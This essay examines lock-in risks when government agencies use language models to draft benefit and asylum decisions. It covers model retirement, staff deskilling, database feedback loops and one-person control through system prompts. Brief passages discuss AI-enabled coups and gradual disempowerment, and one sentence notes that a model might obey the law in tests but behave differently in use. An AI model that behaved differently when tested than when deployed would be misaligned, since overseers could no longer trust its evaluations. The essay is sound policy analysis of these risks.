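As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 1 October 2026 and replace them with GPT-5.1. If the reports are right, the Home Office gave the summariser to all its asylum caseworkers about five months before its underlying model was due to be retired. The department could have kept GPT-4o for another year by fine-tuning its own copy, but nothing public suggests that it did. If it didn't, it has probably moved to another model by now, in which case the 45 failures among 203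 summaries and the earlier pilot results describe a tool that no longer exists.

The replacement depends on where the agency rents the model. Microsoft retires GPT-4o on the same day on its separate cloud for American government customers, but lists GPT-4.1 as the successor there.

A new model can change outcomes even if the law, the prompt and the staff stay the same. Suppose two parents quit their jobs over identical shift changes, and the agency's supplier replaces the model on 1 October. The old model drafts a decision allowing the appeal that comes up in September, and a week later the new model drafts a denial for the other parent. If the old model would have allowed 55% of 500 childcare appeals and the new one allows 40%, 75 more families get a draft denial without any legislature, agency or court having decided that they should.

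Experiments show that such shifts happen, but not how often they would happen in casework. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) found that successive versions of the same model gave different opinions in response to the same prompt. In Posner and Saran's car-accident case, which is closer to casework, GPT-5 applied the damages cap that GPT-4o had tended to avoid. Such a change may be an improvement, but it still alters how the agency applies the law.

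Close cases are probably the most exposed to lock-in. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme put 500 legal disputes to three older models, 20 times each. Only 24 disputes produced unstable answers from all three, so a dispute that drew unstable answers from one model often drew stable answers from another. A legal expert who read contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight they gave each argument, as the decisions of two caseworkers with discretion might.

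An agency could compare the models before the change. Microsoft promises at least 60 days' notice and usually offers the replacement for testing about 90 days before it retires the old model. At the rate the Home Office's specialists checked summaries after the launch, they could review roughly 150 in those 90 days. If the old failure rate was 22%, they would probably detect a rise to 35% with a sample of that size but would usually miss a rise to 27%. The agency could detect smaller differences by running the same past transcripts through both models, if it starts while the old model still works.

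Kim estimates that 82% of developers' moves away from a retired model came after the shutdown date, and fewer than 5% of the developers' messages mentioned a test suite. Some tools failed without anyone noticing. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything, because its error handling turned the failure into a normal-looking result. These were open-source projects, many of them small, and an agency should be more careful. But a casework tool with the same flaw could report "no issues found" on every file for weeks.

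### Staff who can no longer manage without the tool

If an agency uses the time a tool saves to cut jobs, it may be unable to give up the tool later. Suppose the agency decides 10,000 appeals a year, each referee spends 1,500 hours a year on them, and the tool cuts the time per appeal from three hours to 45 minutes, as Nevada's estimate would imply.

| | Before the tool | With the tool | Tool withdrawn after the cuts |
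|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per appeal | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Referees | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Appeals decided in a year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Added to the backlog in a year | 0 | 0 | 7,500 |

If the agency discovers a serious fault in the tool, it can keep issuing faulty decisions or leave 7,500 people waiting while it recruits. Its managers would be under strong pressure to decide that the fault wasn't so serious.

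Skills can also fade without any cuts. If 42% of caseworkers leave each year, as asylum decision-makers recently did, and their replacements learn the job with the tool, then after three years only about a fifth of the staff will have ever worked without it. The real share would fall more slowly, because recent recruits tend to leave sooner than veterans. The agency would still have people who could sign or reject a draft, but fewer who had ever written a decision from scratch.

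There seems to be no study yet of whether caseworkers who use language models lose the ability to decide claims unaided. The best precedent involves older software. Officials at the Dutch student grants office first stopped estimating incomes themselves and later stopped deciding claims unless a student objected. The Colorado trial could suggest the opposite, since the tool raised two weaker adjudicators to their colleagues' standard. An adjudicator who sees good questions every week may learn to ask them herself or may stop trying to think of her own.

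New Zealand may provide a test of staff lock-in. Its government plans to cut 8,700 public service jobs, according to the country's largest trade union, PSA (2026), which accuses ministers of "hoping AI fills the gap". The union represents the people who would lose their jobs, and governments also cut posts to save money. The cuts are not evidence about language models in casework, because the automated benefit system that the country authorised in May doesn't use generative AI. They do show how lock-in could begin, with posts cut before anyone knows whether the software can do the work.

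The Home Office could still go back to working without these tools. In the pilots, the interview summariser saved 23 minutes a case and the policy search tool saved 37, so giving up both would add about an hour to each claim. For 50,000 claims, roughly the size of the queue in late 2025, that is a year's work for 33 caseworkers. The department recruited more than 800 in 2023. It relies on the tools for convenience, so keeping them despite their errors would be a choice.

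### Drafts that become the agency's practice

A reading of the law can become hard to reverse even if nobody chose it. Nevada's tool searches earlier appeals when it drafts a ruling. Suppose a tool like this finds ten old rulings on childcare, six of which deny benefits, and follows the majority. It drafts denials in the next 100 childcare appeals, and referees reverse ten of them. If all 100 rulings go into the database, it will contain 96 childcare denials and 14 awards. A new referee who looks up past rulings will find that 87% were denials and may reasonably conclude that the question is settled, although referees had split six to four before the tool arrived.

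*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of such loops. It defines lock-in as the state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle, which is narrower than defining it by how hard it is to reverse.

In the paper's model, a group of people and one language model all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, every person makes a new, imprecise measurement and combines it with the language model's latest estimate. The language model bases that estimate on what the people believe. The people treat the estimate as independent evidence, but it partly reflects their own earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice.

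Let N be the number of participants, including the language model. Let λ₁ be the weight the language model gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the language model's, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. The group locks in to a false belief when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Above this threshold, the loop multiplies the confidence people feed into it, so their confidence grows exponentially. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no effect on what the group believes, and any early error becomes permanent. At or below the threshold, new evidence eventually outweighs early errors and the group finds the truth.

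A large group can lock in even when everyone heavily discounts everyone else. With 50 referees and both weights at 0.2, the product is 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2, so the group locks in. With both weights at 0.1, the product is 0.5 and the group does not lock in.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model hold opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and consult an "authority" that secretly summarised the group's own views. On all four topics, opinions started out varied and ended up close to one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in words as well as in equations, but the simulated people were language models told to trust the authority and given no new facts to consider.

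Qiu and colleagues also studied about 838,000 conversations that real users had with ChatGPT models through another website over roughly a year. They measured how varied the users' own messages were on moral, political and religious subjects, then checked whether the trend bent downwards when a new version of a model took over. It did at all three version changes they could examine. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures gave results in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers call the evidence early-stage, and they don't know why the drops occurred.

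The mathematics applies only partly to casework. It assumes there is a true value that the group fails to find, whereas "good cause" may have several lawful readings. The risk is that an agency drops all but one of them without deciding to. Confidential case files may never reach a developer's training data, but a search database can create the feedback loop without any training.

Casework is in one respect more exposed to lock-in than public opinion, because officials are supposed to follow earlier decisions and so have a professional reason to give the database a lot of weight. The database also stays in place when the model is replaced, so one model's accidental reading can outlast that model.

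However, the law can break such loops in ways that the mathematical model leaves out. One binding court ruling outweighs 96 signed denials, and a legislature can add a clause on childcare. Agencies also settled into particular readings of the rules long before they had language models, and a settled reading at least lets people plan. But a court can step in only if one of the 96 people denied files an appeal, and she may not if her lawyer looks up the same figures and tells her that such claims nearly always fail.

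### One prompt and thousands of decisions

Suppose a minister wants fewer people to receive unemployment benefit but doesn't want to ask the legislature to change the law. If caseworkers write the decisions, the minister has to instruct all of them, and some will object, leak the instruction or quietly ignore it. But if a model drafts the decisions, one person can make them stricter by adding a sentence to the system prompt.

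An improper instruction is much more likely to go unchallenged when only a few people know about it. If each of 100 caseworkers independently has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing the instruction, the chance that none of them does is about 0.6%. If a language model does the casework and only three people can see and edit its prompt, the chance is 86%. Real officials influence one another, so the first figure is too low, but the difference is still large.

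Several writers have made versions of this argument about society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, each sensible on its own, even if AI never suddenly seizes power. States have had to take account of their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and cooperation. As AI systems take over more of the work, states depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to take account of them.

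*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument about casework doesn't require that assumption, since today's models can already draft a denial, but it does require that agencies stop depending on people who might object.

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and colleagues, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take power. It notes that even dictators have needed others, including soldiers and civil servants, to carry out their orders. The report is about systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development and cyber offence, and these are far more capable than a benefits tool. The point about civil servants still applies on a smaller scale, because a government that can process claims without caseworkers no longer needs their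 consent.

One proposed remedy is to have the AI refuse instead. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to obey the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify this before entrusting such agents with public power, and that the agents should obey the law even when instructed not to.

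In casework, a law-following model would refuse an instruction to deny every childcare claim if the statute required the agency to consider each one. It would offer less protection against an instruction to take the strictest lawful view of every claim, because each denial would be lawful. Human officials sometimes resist that kind of order too, on grounds of decency. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) also questions whether developers can reliably build legal compliance into a model. An agency would have to consider that a model might obey the law in tests and behave differently in use.

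The argument from official refusal can overstate how willing caseworkers are to refuse. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for years in a department staffed by people, although the income averaging it relied on had no lawful basis. Officials have also used their discretion to obstruct policies that voters chose. If a new government is elected on a promise to treat parents more generously, caseworkers who preferred the old approach can delay the change for years. If a language model handled the claims, the government could apply the new policy to all of them the next morning by editing the prompt. Central control can therefore be democratic, provided that the person who edits the prompt has the authority to do so and the public can see the edit.

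This reply also shows why a harsh prompt alone is not lock-in, since the next government can delete the sentence as easily as the last one wrote it. Political lock-in requires a further condition, such as voters never learning that the sentence exists, or the people who control the prompt being able to protect themselves from removal. Voters could remain unaware of the sentence in any agency that keeps its prompts secret. Protection from removal is much less likely to come from a benefits office than from the kind of power seizure that Davidson and colleagues describe.

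### Keeping a way back

It is harder for an agency to stop using a language model than to change how the model is set up. An engineer can edit a prompt and test it on old claims in an afternoon, so defenders of these tools can fairly say that software is easier to change than habit. But the agency meanwhile loses the staff it would need to work without the tool. The Kansas labour department kept one computer system for about five decades, presumably not because it was still the best one available.

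The most useful safeguard is to keep people deciding some claims from start to finish. In the example of 10,000 appeals, an agency could pick 5% at random and have referees decide them without the tool. Those 500 appeals would take 1,125 extra hours, about three-quarters of one post. Every referee would stay in practice, and the agency would learn how the tool's outcomes differ from those of people working alone. These rulings would also weaken the feedback loop by adding new evidence about how officials read the law. Claimants in the 5% might wait longer, and the agency should tell them why.

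Five referees who have kept in practice still can't do the work of 20, so an agency that has cut its posts also needs a plan for hiring quickly. It could lower the risk by cutting posts only after the tool has kept working through at least one change of model.

Archived model versions would let an agency rerun a disputed decision or return to an earlier model after a bad upgrade. An agency can keep old versions of an open model that it runs on its own machines, like the one Colorado's labour department hosts, but usually not of a rented one. Lu and colleagues note that a government can pay for a dedicated copy whose version won't change unexpectedly, but Microsoft's reserved service, at least, retires models too. According to Kim, Anthropic has promised to preserve its retired models, but that doesn't mean customers will be able to run them. Any agency can at least keep the old model's drafts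 for a fixed set of sample claims to compare with the new model's.

Publishing prompts would counter the secrecy that political lock-in depends on, and a dated history of changes would show who altered what. Britain already has a public register of the algorithms that government bodies use, but neither asylum tool is on it. According to Illingworth, the Home Office says that its records "are being completed retrospectively". An entry that named the model and recorded each replacement would also have shown what happened on 1 October.

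The agency should negotiate exit terms before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the business. The terms should let the agency take its prompts, search index and correction records in a form that another company can use, and require the supplier to keep the old service running during the move. Lu and colleagues recommend using several suppliers. A second supplier makes leaving easier, but the agency must then test two models and may find that they produce different interpretations of the law.

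If permission to use the tool expires after three years, the agency has to make a case for continuing, or its use ends by default. But an expiry date does little unless the agency has also kept enough staff who can decide claims without the tool. If it hasn't, a legislature facing 7,500 extra people in the queue would renew permission regardless of the evaluation's results.
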